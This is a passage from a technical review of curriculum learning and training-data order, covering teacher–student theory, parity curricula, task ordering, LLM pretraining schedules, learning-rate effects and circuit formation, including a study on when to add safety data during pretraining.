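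Each new example changes $Q_r$, $Q_i$ and $R$ by an amount that depends only on their current values and the training settings. Without weight decay, the update for the irrelevant weights has the form

$$Q_i \leftarrow Q_i+\frac1N\Big[2\eta\,\mathbb{E}[\delta\,\sigma'\lambda_i]+(1-\rho)\,\Delta\,\eta^2\,\mathbb{E}[\delta^2\sigma'^2]\Big]$$

Here $\delta$ is the student's error, $\sigma'$ is the slope of its output function, and $\lambda_i$ is the irrelevant inputs' contribution to its output. The first term usually shrinks the irrelevant weights, because they cause errors. The second is noise that enlarges them, and it grows with the squared error. If $\Delta=0$, both terms vanish, so easy examples do not change the irrelevant weights.

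### Why order matters when each example appears once

A linear version of this model is simple enough to solve by hand. Let $r$ be the squared error in the relevant weights and $i$ the squared size of the irrelevant ones. Half the inputs are relevant, the learning rate is 1, and one unit of time is $N$ examples. On easy examples,

$$\frac{dr}{dt}=-1.5\,r,\qquad \frac{di}{dt}=0$$

and on hard ones,

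$$\frac{dr}{dt}=-1.5\,r+0.5\,i,\qquad \frac{di}{dt}=-1.5\,i+0.5\,r$$

The terms with 0.5 are noise, because errors due to one set of weights also disturb the other. The table gives the final error on hard examples, $r+i$, after training on $N$ easy and $N$ hard examples once each, starting from $r=1$. In the last column, half of the easy examples come first and half come last.

| Initial $i$ | Easy first | Shuffled | Hard first | Easy–hard–easy |
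|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.082 | 0.121 | 0.172 | 0.111 |
| 1 | 0.450 | 0.423 | 0.450 | 0.418 |
| 3 | 1.186 | 1.026 | 1.005 | 1.031 |

If the irrelevant weights start at zero, hard examples at first only add noise to them. Reducing $r$ beforehand is better because it leaves less error to cause this noise. If the irrelevant weights start large, they disturb the relevant weights throughout the hard stage. Easy examples are then more useful after that stage, when they can correct the relevant weights.

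Saglietti and colleagues found the same dependence on the initial weights in the full model. When they tuned the learning rate, weight decay and initial weights separately for each order, easy-first training beat shuffled training at every dataset size they tested. Hard-first training was the best of the three orders only for some small datasets with few easy examples. With large initial weights, easy-first training was ahead during the easy stage but then fell behind both shuffled and hard-first training.

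All three orders used the same examples once each. The gain was modest and mostly in speed, with little effect on the student's final accuracy. It disappeared when nearly all the inputs were relevant.

### Choosing the order by control theory

A less obvious order might do better than these three. Control theory, the mathematics of steering a changing system towards a goal, provides a way to search for one. *An Optimal Control Approach to Sequential Machine Teaching* (2018) used it to look for the training sequence that teaches a simple learner fastest, and found sequences far more efficient than those chosen by common rules of thumb.

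In *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning*, Mignacco and Mori (2025) applied the approach to the teacher–student model. They could optimise the schedule without searching over every weight because a few numbers describe the whole student. Their main example used $12N$ training examples, half easy and half hard, with a constant learning rate and no weight decay.

The best schedule was easy–hard–easy, which is also narrowly the best in the middle row of the table above. Hard-first training aligned the relevant weights better with the teacher's, easy-first training kept the irrelevant weights smaller, and the mixed schedule balanced the two. With strong weight decay, hard-first training became the best choice because the decay already kept the irrelevant weights small.

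The best order changed again when Mignacco and Mori optimised it jointly with the learning rate. Easy-first training was then best in every setting they considered, and its error was much lower than with any constant rate. The best learning rate rose at first, then declined gradually, and dropped sharply when the hard examples began. The unusual easy–hard–easy order may therefore have compensated for a constant learning rate. Pawlak's experiments, described earlier, also showed that much of an apparent effect of early data can depend on the learning rate.

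Easy–hard–easy training beat both easy-first and hard-first training in a convolutional network that classified CIFAR-10 images amid clutter. If the theory applies here too, optimising the learning rate along with the order of examples should make easy-first training the best.

### Stored data and a link between stages

Most networks train on each example many times. Saglietti and colleagues therefore also studied a student that trains on the easy examples until its weights stop changing, then does the same on the hard ones. The curriculum has no benefit in this case, because the second-stage loss is convex with a single minimum, and the student reaches the same final weights regardless of what it learned in the first stage.

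To give the student a memory of the first stage, they added a penalty for moving away from the weights $W_1$ that it had learned there:

$$L_2(W)+\frac{\gamma_{12}}{2}\lVert W-W_1\rVert^2$$

Suppose a model has one weight, the first stage leaves it at 0, and the second-stage loss is $\tfrac12(W-1)^2$. Without the penalty, the weight always ends the second stage at 1. With $\gamma_{12}=1$, it ends at 0.5, halfway between the two solutions.

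With a well-chosen penalty, easy-first training gave higher final accuracy than shuffled training, and the gain was larger than when each example appeared only once. The gain was greatest when few inputs were relevant and the fraction of easy examples was similar to the fraction of relevant inputs. When more than half of the inputs were relevant, splitting the data into stages could reduce accuracy.

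Hard-first training with the penalty also beat shuffled training in nearly all cases, so part of this gain comes from separating easy and hard examples and linking the stages with the penalty, rather than from the order itself. Shuffled training used neither the penalty nor the difficulty labels.

The vanishing benefit resembles what Wu and colleagues found with long training on standard image sets. Their networks were not convex, so an early stage could in principle have had a lasting effect, but Saglietti and colleagues suggest that typical learning rates and training lengths may remove it.

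Tests with irrelevant input added give the theory more support. The researchers placed two CIFAR-10 photographs side by side and trained a single-layer network to classify the left one. They set the difficulty by varying the contrast of the right one. With the penalty, easy-first training improved accuracy on hard images, particularly when many of the examples were easy. They also cite experiments by Pashler and Mozer in which people learned to sort cartoon figures. Starting with exaggerated differences helped a lot when 75% of the figures' features were irrelevant, but not when none were.

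### Why parity is hard to learn

For some tasks, the choice of early training data can determine whether a network finds a solution in a feasible time. The standard example is parity. Each input has $d$ bits, each equal to 1 or −1, and the label is the product of $k$ of them. The network has to learn which $k$ bits matter.

In this example, the input is three bits and the label is $y=x_1x_2$, so the third bit doesn't affect it. The table shows the average label when a given bit is 1 and when it is −1. In the biased data, each bit is 1 with probability 0.9.

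| Bit | Unbiased data: bit is 1 | Unbiased data: bit is −1 | Biased data: bit is 1 | Biased data: bit is −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| $x_3$ | 0 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In unbiased data, no single bit carries any information about the label. A network that has found one of the two relevant bits predicts the label no better than one that has found neither, so gradient descent has little signal to follow. In the biased data, the average label depends on each relevant bit but not on the irrelevant one.

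For a parity of $k$ bits with an average value of $\mu$, the covariance between the label and a relevant bit is

$$\mu^{k-1}-\mu^{k+1}$$

and the covariance with an irrelevant bit is zero. For 20 relevant bits, the signal is about 0.037 if each bit is 1 with probability 39/40, but only 0.0000014 if the probability is 3/4. Long parities therefore need strongly biased data.

A network trained only on biased data can fit those examples and still give wrong answers on unbiased ones. With 100 bits, each equal to +1 with probability 39/40, a typical biased input has two or three bits equal to −1, while a typical unbiased input has about 50.

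### Biased inputs first

Cornacchia and Mossel (2023), in *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities*, proved that a two-stage curriculum solves this problem. In their proofs, the first layer of a two-layer network trains on one large batch of biased inputs, which reveals the relevant bits. The second layer then trains on unbiased inputs. The total computation depends on the loss, ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on the target error:

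- With hinge loss, a common loss for classification, a network with about $d^2$ hidden units learns in about $d^{19}$ operations.
- With a less common loss, which rewards the network when its output varies together with the label, about $k$ hidden units and $d^3k^8$ operations are enough.

Without a curriculum, the computation required grows at least as fast as $d$ to a power proportional to $k$. Abbe and Sandon proved this lower bound for gradient-based training with limited precision on unbiased inputs, whatever the network's architecture. The upper bounds for training with a curriculum are too loose to predict actual running times (for 100 bits, $d^{19}$ is $10^{38}$), but they show that the exponent does not grow with $k$, so the gap is very large when $k$ is large.

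Experiments with ordinary training of both layers support the theory. A two-layer network with 100 hidden units learned a 20-bit parity on 100-bit inputs in 16,000 epochs when it trained first on strongly biased inputs. Without that stage, it was still no better than chance after 25,000 epochs. During the biased stage, its error on unbiased inputs stayed at 50%, so testing on those inputs alone would not have shown that it was learning anything. The error dropped quickly after the switch to unbiased inputs.

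This curriculum changes which inputs the network sees as well as their order, because the comparison network never sees biased inputs. It also requires someone to supply labelled examples with any chosen bias.

A curriculum with only a few stages does not work for every task. Cornacchia and Mossel considered a function that equals one parity when few bits are 1 and a different parity when many are. An early stage of biased inputs may train the network only on the first parity, which does not help it learn the second. They proved that for any curriculum with a fixed number of stages that ends on unbiased inputs, there is a function of this kind that networks of reasonable size cannot learn. They conjecture that changing the bias gradually would help, because the network would then train on inputs across the full range, from few 1s to many.

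### Finding the easy examples in one dataset

*Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi, 2023) compares curriculum training with ordinary training on the same dataset. A small fraction $\rho$ of the inputs are sparse, meaning few of their bits equal −1, and the rest are unbiased. The curriculum trains on the sparse inputs before switching to batches from the whole dataset, which ordinary training uses from the start.

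The results below are for a parity of fixed length and again ignore logarithmic factors:

- **With the curriculum**, a two-layer ReLU network with a number of weights proportional to $d$ learns the parity in about $d$ steps. The proof trains one layer at a time, uses the covariance-based loss and requires $\rho$ to be no more than about $1/\sqrt d$.
- **Without it**, fully connected networks of a similar size and any depth need about $d^2$ steps or more if $\rho$ is below about $1/d^4$ and the parity has at least six bits.

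The first result covers gradient descent with or without random noise added to each step, and the second applies to the version with noise.

The curriculum and shuffled runs share a dataset, but their exposure to its examples differs. In the first stage, the curriculum run trains only on sparse inputs. With $d=100$ and $\rho=1/d^4$, only one input in 100 million is sparse, so the sparse inputs in a shuffled batch have almost no influence on its average gradient. The dataset must also be extremely large to contain enough sparse inputs for the curriculum. If the shuffled run continued through the whole dataset, it would train on every sparse input, and the lower bound is too weak to show whether it would still fail. The theorem therefore proves that choosing examples can save steps, but not that order matters when exposure is equal.

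Experiments showed similar savings under less extreme conditions. A network with four hidden layers learned a five-bit parity on 100-bit inputs, where sparse inputs had an average of one bit equal to −1. Ordinary training took longer as sparse inputs became rarer in the full mixture, while the number of steps with the curriculum did not depend on their frequency. When half of the inputs were sparse, the curriculum was harmful, since ordinary training already had plenty of useful examples.

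The curriculum also reduced the amount of data the network needed, most of all when 1% of the inputs were sparse. But with a million examples, ordinary training could learn this parity even with no sparse inputs. When the target was the sum of a five-bit parity and a separate six-bit one, the curriculum helped mainly with the five-bit part, and it hardly helped with the sum of a two-bit and a six-bit parity.

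### Separate skills before their combination

Animal trainers often teach the parts of a task before the whole, a method called shaping. *Why Do Animals Need Shaping?* (Lee, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe, 2024) models shaping with a student that learns from rewards. Each skill is a yes-or-no decision with its own set of weights. In the full task, the student combines the skills and must also learn how much weight to give each one. It updates its weights only after making $T$ correct choices in a row.

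A beginner makes each choice correctly half the time, so with $T=10$ only about one attempt in 1,000 leads to an update. Learning one skill takes a time proportional to

$$\frac{2^{T-2}}{T-2}$$

If the student has already mastered the skills, it makes more correct choices when it begins the full task. Let $P_0$ be its chance of a correct choice at that point. Learning the combination then takes a time proportional to $P_0^{\,2-T}/(T-1)$. For two skills and direct training on the full task, the time is instead proportional to

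$$\frac{2^{T-2}}{T-2}\cdot\frac{1}{a_1^2+a_2^2}$$

where $a_k$ is the student's initial weight on skill $k$ multiplied by the correct weight.

Suppose $T=10$ and the initial weights are a poor match, with $a_1+a_2=0.5$, so $P_0$ is about two-thirds. Learning the two skills takes about 64 units of time and learning to combine them takes about 3, compared with 128 to 256 for direct training. These formulas leave out constant factors, so only the rough ratio is meaningful. If the initial weights were correct and equal, both methods would take about 64 units. Learning the skills first therefore helps when the student's initial weights on them are a poor match.

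Lee and colleagues also found that this curriculum made learning more robust to noise. When they added modest noise to the skill-weight updates and more noise to the combination-weight updates, direct training could fail while the staged student succeeded.

The staged student receives separate feedback on each skill and the directly trained student does not, so they differ in more than the order of training. The model also gives every skill its own module from the start. It can show how quickly those modules learn, but not whether a curriculum would cause a shared network to form them. Because the skills are independent, the order of learning them makes no difference.

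### The order of whole tasks

Even in a linear network, order can have a lasting effect if the network learns several tasks one after another. Li and Hiratani (2025), in *Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks*, studied tasks whose inputs vary in only a few of many possible directions. Each task therefore leaves most of the weights free, and these can retain what the network learned from earlier tasks, so the argument about a single minimum does not apply.

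They derived the average total error over all tasks at the end of training:

$$\bar\epsilon=\left\lVert (C^{\text{out}})^{1/2}\left(I-(I+C^{\text{in},U})^{-1}C^{\text{in}}\right)\right\rVert_F^2$$

The matrix $C^{\text{in}}$ contains the similarities between the tasks' inputs, with the tasks in training order, and $C^{\text{out}}$ contains those between their outputs. $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Order matters because $C^{\text{in},U}$ keeps only the entries above the diagonal, and reordering the tasks changes them.

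For example, suppose tasks A and B have an input similarity of 0.8, task C has a similarity of 0.2 to each of them, and every entry of $C^{\text{out}}$ is 1. An untrained network has a total error of 3. Training on the three tasks in turn gives these results:

| Order | Final error |
|---|---|
| C, A, B | 0.053 |
| A, C, B | 0.037 |
| A, B, C | 0.120 |

Li and Hiratani derived two rules for ordering tasks. Tasks should run from least to most typical, and consecutive tasks should be dissimilar. The worst order in the table breaks both rules, while the best order separates A from B and ends on a typical task. The first rule worked reliably only when the tasks were fairly similar on average.

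Both rules also improved accuracy in image classification, with fully connected and convolutional networks. Every order includes each task once, so the improvement comes from the order alone. But order matters here because the network forgets earlier tasks, since it stops training on each one when it moves to the next. In the linear model, a final stage of training on all the tasks together could remove the remaining error.

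### Predictions and experiments

The benefits in these models depend on quite different conditions:

| Model | Main condition for the benefit | Equal exposure? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Hard examples have noisier labels | No |
| One-layer student, examples seen once | Many irrelevant inputs and small initial weights | Yes |
| One-layer student, stored data | A penalty links the stages | Same examples, but a different loss |
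| Parity, biased inputs first | Labelled biased inputs are available | No |
| Parity, mixed dataset | Sparse inputs are rare but easy to identify | No |
| Combining skills | Separate modules and a poor initial combination | No |
| Sequence of tasks | Each task leaves many weights free | Yes |

Standard image datasets do not clearly meet most of these conditions. The exceptions that Wu and colleagues found, short training budgets and noisy labels, are roughly what we would expect from the first two rows.

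The parity results may help explain why most networks failed on the copying task of Bruijns and colleagues when the two rules were mixed equally, while an uneven mixture worked even without a schedule. Ordinary training on a parity also works well when sparse inputs are common. In both cases, the network may need enough examples that provide an early signal, and a curriculum is only one way to supply them. However, no one has shown that the copying task is hard for the same mathematical reason as parity.

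We can learn less from these models about which mechanism forms. A one-layer student has essentially one way to compute each rule, so two students that give the same answers to all inputs also have the same mechanism. The parity networks have two or more layers and could solve the task in several ways, but the studies compare their accuracy and training time, not their circuits. The deep linear networks with two pathways, described earlier, are the clearest solvable case in which training history changes the mechanism while the answers stay the same.

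## Does data order matter inside large language models?

Language models usually train on most of their text only once, so the order of the data determines how developed the network is when it sees each text. Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining An Analysis of Learning Dynamics*, tested the effect of order alone. They cut the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, into samples of 2,048 tokens and scored each sample in three ways:

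- **Age of acquisition** is the average age at which people learn the sample's words.
- **Word frequency** is how common the words are in everyday English.
- **Verb variation** is the number of different verbs divided by the square root of the total number of verbs.

Three curricula sorted the training samples from the lowest score to the highest, and a fourth order was random. The models used the Pythia design and trained on the same 300 billion tokens, seeing each sample once. Models with 14 million to 410 million parameters trained in all four orders, but a billion-parameter model trained only in the random and verb-variation orders.

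Many of the low-scoring samples were code, markup or tables rather than simple English, partly because the scoring software gave a zero to any word it did not recognise. Samples with lower scores still tended to have a lower loss (the average correlations were between 0.62 and 0.76), so they were easy in that sense.

### Steadier training in small models

Random order made training less stable in the small models. In models with up to 70 million parameters, it usually gave noisier gradients. Noise here is the variance of the gradient between batches divided by the squared size of the average gradient. In models with up to 160 million parameters, the loss under random order began to rise again late in training, while a few directions came to dominate the final layer, which scores the tokens. The sorted orders largely avoided this. The difference would not have appeared in runs of 10 to 60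 billion tokens, because all four orders looked alike at that stage.

The differences were small by 410 million parameters and remained small at a billion. The final layer of a small model has too few dimensions to represent the probabilities of tens of thousands of tokens well. Elgaar and Amiri think sorting the data helps keep training stable as the model approaches this limit. If so, larger models have less to gain from sorting.

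Sorting also changed accuracy on some grammar tests. On one type of question in BLiMP, the collection of sentence pairs used in the BERT experiment, the 31-million-parameter model scored 74.2% with the verb-variation order and 55.5% with random order. At 410 million parameters, it scored 82.2% with the verb-variation order and 83.7% with random order. The frequency order lowered accuracy on phrases such as "at most" by an average of 14 points, but raised it slightly in the largest model tested. Elgaar and Amiri chose these tests because the differences were large, and most model sizes had only one run per order, so some of the gaps may be due to chance.

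They also trained a 31-million-parameter model on the verb-variation order in reverse. Its average accuracy on eight benchmarks was lower than with the original order for most of training, and the late advantage disappeared. The final layer still ended in better condition than under random order, so some of the stability came from sorting itself, regardless of direction. Reversal also put the samples with the highest verb variation first. These include many verb lists from dictionaries, which are a poor start to training for reasons unrelated to difficulty.

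The orders also changed when each kind of text appeared. The frequency order put much of the code from GitHub and StackExchange early, medical abstracts near the middle and general web pages late. Any effect could come from this sequence of subjects rather than from the words themselves. Sorting the samples within each source and keeping the mix of sources constant would distinguish the two.

### One sequence of phases

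To find out whether sorting changed the course of learning, Elgaar and Amiri used a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that divides a sequence of measurements into a few recurring states:

1. At each checkpoint they calculated 14 statistics of the weights, such as their average size, their variance and the average singular value of the weight matrices (a measure of how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs).
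2. They fitted one hidden Markov model to the runs of the 14-million-parameter networks in all four orders. Each state has typical values for the 14 statistics and a probability of changing to each other state.
3. They read off which state each network was in at each checkpoint, and for how long.

Five states gave the best fit. By this measure, the order of the data changed how long networks spent in the states, but not the sequence in which they passed through them. The frequency order lengthened one early phase, and the other two curricula lengthened a later one.

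The measure is too coarse to rule out that data order changes the model's mechanisms. Most of the 14 statistics are averages over all the weights or weight matrices, so a change in a few attention heads would hardly affect them. Singular values also leave out direction, so a head that attends to the previous token could have matrices with the same singular values as one that attends to the first token of the text. Because a single model covered all four orders, the analysis looked for phases they had in common. It could have found a phase that occurred in only one order only if that phase stood out in the 14 statistics.

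### The order in which skills appear

Models may learn skills in a fairly fixed order even when nobody arranges the data. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested ten models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters on 91 small tasks as the models trained on up to a trillion tokens. Some tasks were simple, such as turning "run" into "running", and others combined simple ones, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". The researchers counted a skill as learned at the first checkpoint where accuracy passed 80%.

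The models learned the tasks in much the same order. The rank correlation between pairs of models averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Copying came first, followed by simple changes to words, then translation and other tasks that need stored knowledge, with many of the combined tasks last. The correlation was 0.87 between Amber and Crystal, which trained on very different mixtures, one mostly natural language and the other rich in code.

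In 54 of 76 cases, the models learned a combined task no earlier than its parts. In 19 cases they learned it before one of its parts, and in 3 before both. Those last 3 cases all involved picking out the first letter of a word.

The agreement depends on how the researchers define learning. When they replaced the fixed threshold with a fraction of each model's own best score, the correlations fell substantially. Liu and colleagues suggest that this second definition is misleading for weak models, since a model that never exceeds 10% accuracy can reach most of its best score without being able to do the task. But the fixed threshold may also exaggerate the agreement. Tasks that a model never learned were tied for last place, so failing the same hard tasks would raise the correlation between two models.

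Liu and colleagues also found that tasks with similar activity inside the model had similar learning curves. For each task, they averaged the network's activity, or the output of selected attention heads, over prompts that the model answered correctly. They then used the similarity between these averages to predict the learning curve of a combined task they had left out, explaining 68–84% of its variation on average. Their results suggest that a curriculum would have to work against a strong natural order of learning. But they did not trace the circuits or change the order of the data, so the results do not show whether a curriculum would change how the model performs each skill.

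### A falling learning rate makes late data count less

Most language models train with a learning rate that falls towards the end. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, point out that the rate then acts as a hidden weight on each example, because it multiplies the example's gradient. Adding it to the formula for total exposure gives

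$$E_\eta(x) = \sum_t \eta_t\, p_t(x)\, w_t(x)$$

Reordering leaves $E(x)$ unchanged but changes $E_\eta(x)$. If the learning rate falls linearly to zero, the first tenth of the data accounts for 19% of the total step size and the last tenth for 1%, so moving a text from the beginning to the end also reduces its weight. This complicates the interpretation of Elgaar and Amiri's reversed run, which kept Pythia's falling learning rate, because reversal also changed which samples had the largest steps.

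Luo and colleagues tested the idea by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 30 billion tokens of web text. They compared random order with ordering the text from lowest to highest quality, as scored by a text classifier. With a constant learning rate, the quality order led to a much lower loss on held-out, high-quality text. Most of this advantage disappeared when the learning rate fell during training, and the advantage was smaller when the rate fell faster or for longer.

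With a constant learning rate, however, large steps keep the weights moving around a good solution instead of settling into it. Luo and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging the weights of the last six checkpoints. The table shows average benchmark scores in per cent.

| Learning rate | Random order | Rising quality |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual fall (cosine schedule) | 49.13 | 49.73 |
| Constant, then a fall at the end | 50.56 | 50.34 |
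| Constant, with averaged checkpoints | 49.94 | 50.95 |

Averaging checkpoints and lowering the learning rate only to about a third of its peak worked better still. The best result was about 1.6 points higher than training in random order with a standard schedule.

The gain comes partly from the data the model saw last. Training in reverse order at a constant learning rate made the loss on high-quality text rise during training, probably because the data became less and less like the test data. The sorted and random runs also ended on different data, so comparing them can't show that order has a lasting effect.

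### Where to put the best data

Later experiments changed the data and the learning rate together. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) took a 630-million-parameter model already trained on 200 billion tokens of web text and trained it on another 21 billion tokens, of which between 10% and 48% were mathematics. It either saved all the mathematics for the end or introduced the same number of mathematics tokens earlier, mixed with web text.

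Mixing gave a lower loss on mathematics than saving the mathematics for the end when the learning rate fell throughout this stage, but saving it for the end was best when the rate was constant. A larger model of a different design, with 3 billion parameters in total, showed the same reversal.

The learning rate schedule helps to explain this. If 10% of the training tokens are mathematics, they can fill the last tenth of training, or they can be mixed with web text to make up half of the last fifth. If the learning rate falls linearly to zero over training, it averages 5% of its peak over the last tenth and 10% over the last fifth, so mixing doubles the average step size for the mathematics. At a constant learning rate, mixing has no such benefit, and it leaves more time for web text to weaken what the model has learned.

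The best schedules kept the learning rate high after mathematics was added to the training data and lowered it only near the end. In all 19 sets of runs that varied the timing of this decrease, the best results came when it took up the last 10–40% of the period containing mathematics.

Other studies suggest that the very end of training can be a poor place for valuable data. In *Straight to Zero* (2025), models whose learning rate fell to zero had the lowest loss on batches seen slightly before the end. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) inserted the same high-quality data into a different tenth of training in each run. The best position was where a finished model had the lowest loss on its own training batches. If the learning rate dropped sharply partway through, that position could be well before the end.

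These studies explain why curricula for language models have had mixed results. But they measured loss and benchmark scores, which don't show whether data order changes the circuits a model learns. A model that learns more mathematics from the same tokens may use the same circuits as one that learns less.

### The staged recipes of open models

Developers of open models commonly train them in stages. Llama 3's data mixture changed during training. OLMo 2 had a long first stage and a shorter second one, often called mid-training, with a larger share of high-quality text, and Olmo 3 added a stage for long documents. *MiniLingua* (2025) describes a smaller model in more detail. High-quality data made up 30% of its mixture for the last 10% of training, while the learning rate fell to zero.

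Such recipes change several things at once, so their learning curves are hard to interpret. *MiniLingua* attributes a sharp fall in loss during the last stage to the better data, but lowering the learning rate can cause such a fall by itself. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) explains this by comparing training to following a river through a steep valley. Large steps move the weights along the river but also bounce them between the valley's sides, which keeps the loss high. Smaller steps let the weights settle to the bottom, and the loss falls to reflect the progress already made. In *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), the loss fell quickly once the learning rate began to drop, even when the data stayed the same. Adding more curated text over the last 10% of training improved benchmark scores under that schedule but slightly lowered them under a cosine schedule.

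The recipes show that staging can be useful in practice, but without a matching run on the same data in shuffled order, they can't establish whether it changes a model's mechanisms. Researchers could compare published checkpoints from before and after a stage to see whether a circuit changed, but they couldn't tell from this whether the new data, the lower learning rate or further training caused the change.

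### Learning facts about invented people

A smaller experiment shows more clearly how a circuit forms under a schedule. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a 44-million-parameter transformer on short biographies of invented people. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer, and the researchers tested the model on sentences it had not seen.

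The model first learned which answers were common, such as the usual employers. Its loss then plateaued before it began to learn facts about individuals. The plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people.

Earlier studies of language models suggest that recalling a fact takes three steps. Early attention layers gather the parts of a name at its last token, feed-forward layers retrieve what the network has stored about that person, and later attention layers extract the attribute needed to continue the sentence. Zucchet and colleagues suspected that the plateau lasts until these attention mechanisms have formed. Until then, errors in predicting an attribute produce little useful learning at the name, where the network needs to store the fact.

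To test this, they saved checkpoints from one model and trained a new model from scratch, replacing its attention patterns with those from a checkpoint. This resembles the clamping experiments on induction heads. The new model had no plateau when the patterns came from after the first model's plateau. Patterns from very early in training were worse than those of an untrained network, probably because the model was then attending to the kind of attribute and ignoring the name.

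The data can also shorten the plateau. When some people appeared more often than others, the attention circuit formed sooner, but the model learned more slowly about the rare people. Training on a subset of people first and everyone afterwards avoided this trade-off. By the end of training, the model had learned more than one trained on everyone throughout.

The schedule appears to change how quickly the circuit forms, which affects how much the model stores. Suppose the plateau takes 10,000 of 16,000 training steps. Shortening it to 4,000 would double the time left for learning facts, from 6,000 steps to 12,000. The schedule also made some people appear more often than others in the training data, and the researchers did not compare the final circuits under the two schedules.

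When the model was then trained on new people, it quickly lost much of what it knew about the original ones, before it had learned much about the new ones. Its attention patterns stayed almost the same, and a small network with no attention showed the same forgetting, so the damage was probably to the facts stored in the feed-forward layers. Mixing in some of the original people's biographies reduced the final loss but did not prevent the early drop. Later data can therefore overwrite stored facts while leaving much of the mechanism that retrieves them in place.

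### When safety data are introduced

Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests after pretraining, as in the small-scale refusal experiments described earlier. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) instead added safety data during pretraining. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens and introduced the safety data at the start, after 20% of training, after 60% or never. Before the safety data was introduced, the models trained only on text rated safe. The safety data included examples of refusals, as well as harmful texts rewritten to explain the danger. One version also used a special tag to mark harmful text.

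The best starting point for behaviour depended on how the researchers generated and tested the answers:

| Test | Safest starting point |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling, after pretraining | 20% or 60% |
| Ordinary sampling, after further training on mathematics | about 20% |
| Search that avoids text likely to lead to the harmful tag | the beginning |
| The same search, against prompts optimised to defeat refusals | 20% or 60% |

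With ordinary sampling, the timing made no clear difference to how well the models resisted the optimised prompts.

Sam and colleagues trained linear probes to distinguish safe from harmful text using the activity of the final layer. The probes worked best on models that had safety data from the beginning of training, though the improvement was slight without tags. An early start also helped the search, perhaps because the search relies on the model to predict the tag accurately. But the models with the clearest internal separation between safe and harmful text were not the safest under ordinary sampling, and the researchers did not test whether the models used the information the probes detected.

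Models that started on safety data earlier also saw more of it, since the models trained on the mixture containing it for 600, 480, 240 or 0 billion tokens. Sam and colleagues argue that timing matters beyond quantity, because more safety data did not consistently make the models safer. The same result could also occur if a moderate quantity works best. A stronger test would train one model on the safety data early and another on the same data late, then put both through the same final stage. It would also repeat the pretraining, since the reported spread in behaviour comes from sampling the answers several times.

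### Circuits in billion-parameter models

None of these studies compares circuits across data orders in a model with a billion parameters or more. Elgaar and Amiri have a pair of models that size trained on the same samples in different orders, but they did not examine the models' circuits. The billion-parameter HAPAX experiment compared attention heads, but it changed which tokens counted in the loss, not their order.

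Xu followed three models of about this size that differed in their training data or design. In all three, induction heads formed within roughly the first 2% of training. The development of another common type of head, which attends mostly to the first token of a text, varied much more. The share of these heads jumped from 7% to 70% between two neighbouring checkpoints in OLMo 1B, but rose gradually in Pythia 1B. The share also rose gradually in the third model, which was trained on the same collection of text as OLMo 1B but had a different design, so the data alone can't explain the jump.

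These results also suggest that comparing two data orders requires ablations as well as attention scores. When some early induction heads changed their attention patterns, Xu ablated them. Those that had switched to attending to the first token no longer contributed to induction, but those that had switched to finding earlier copies of the current token still did. A comparison based only on attention scores would count both as lost induction heads.
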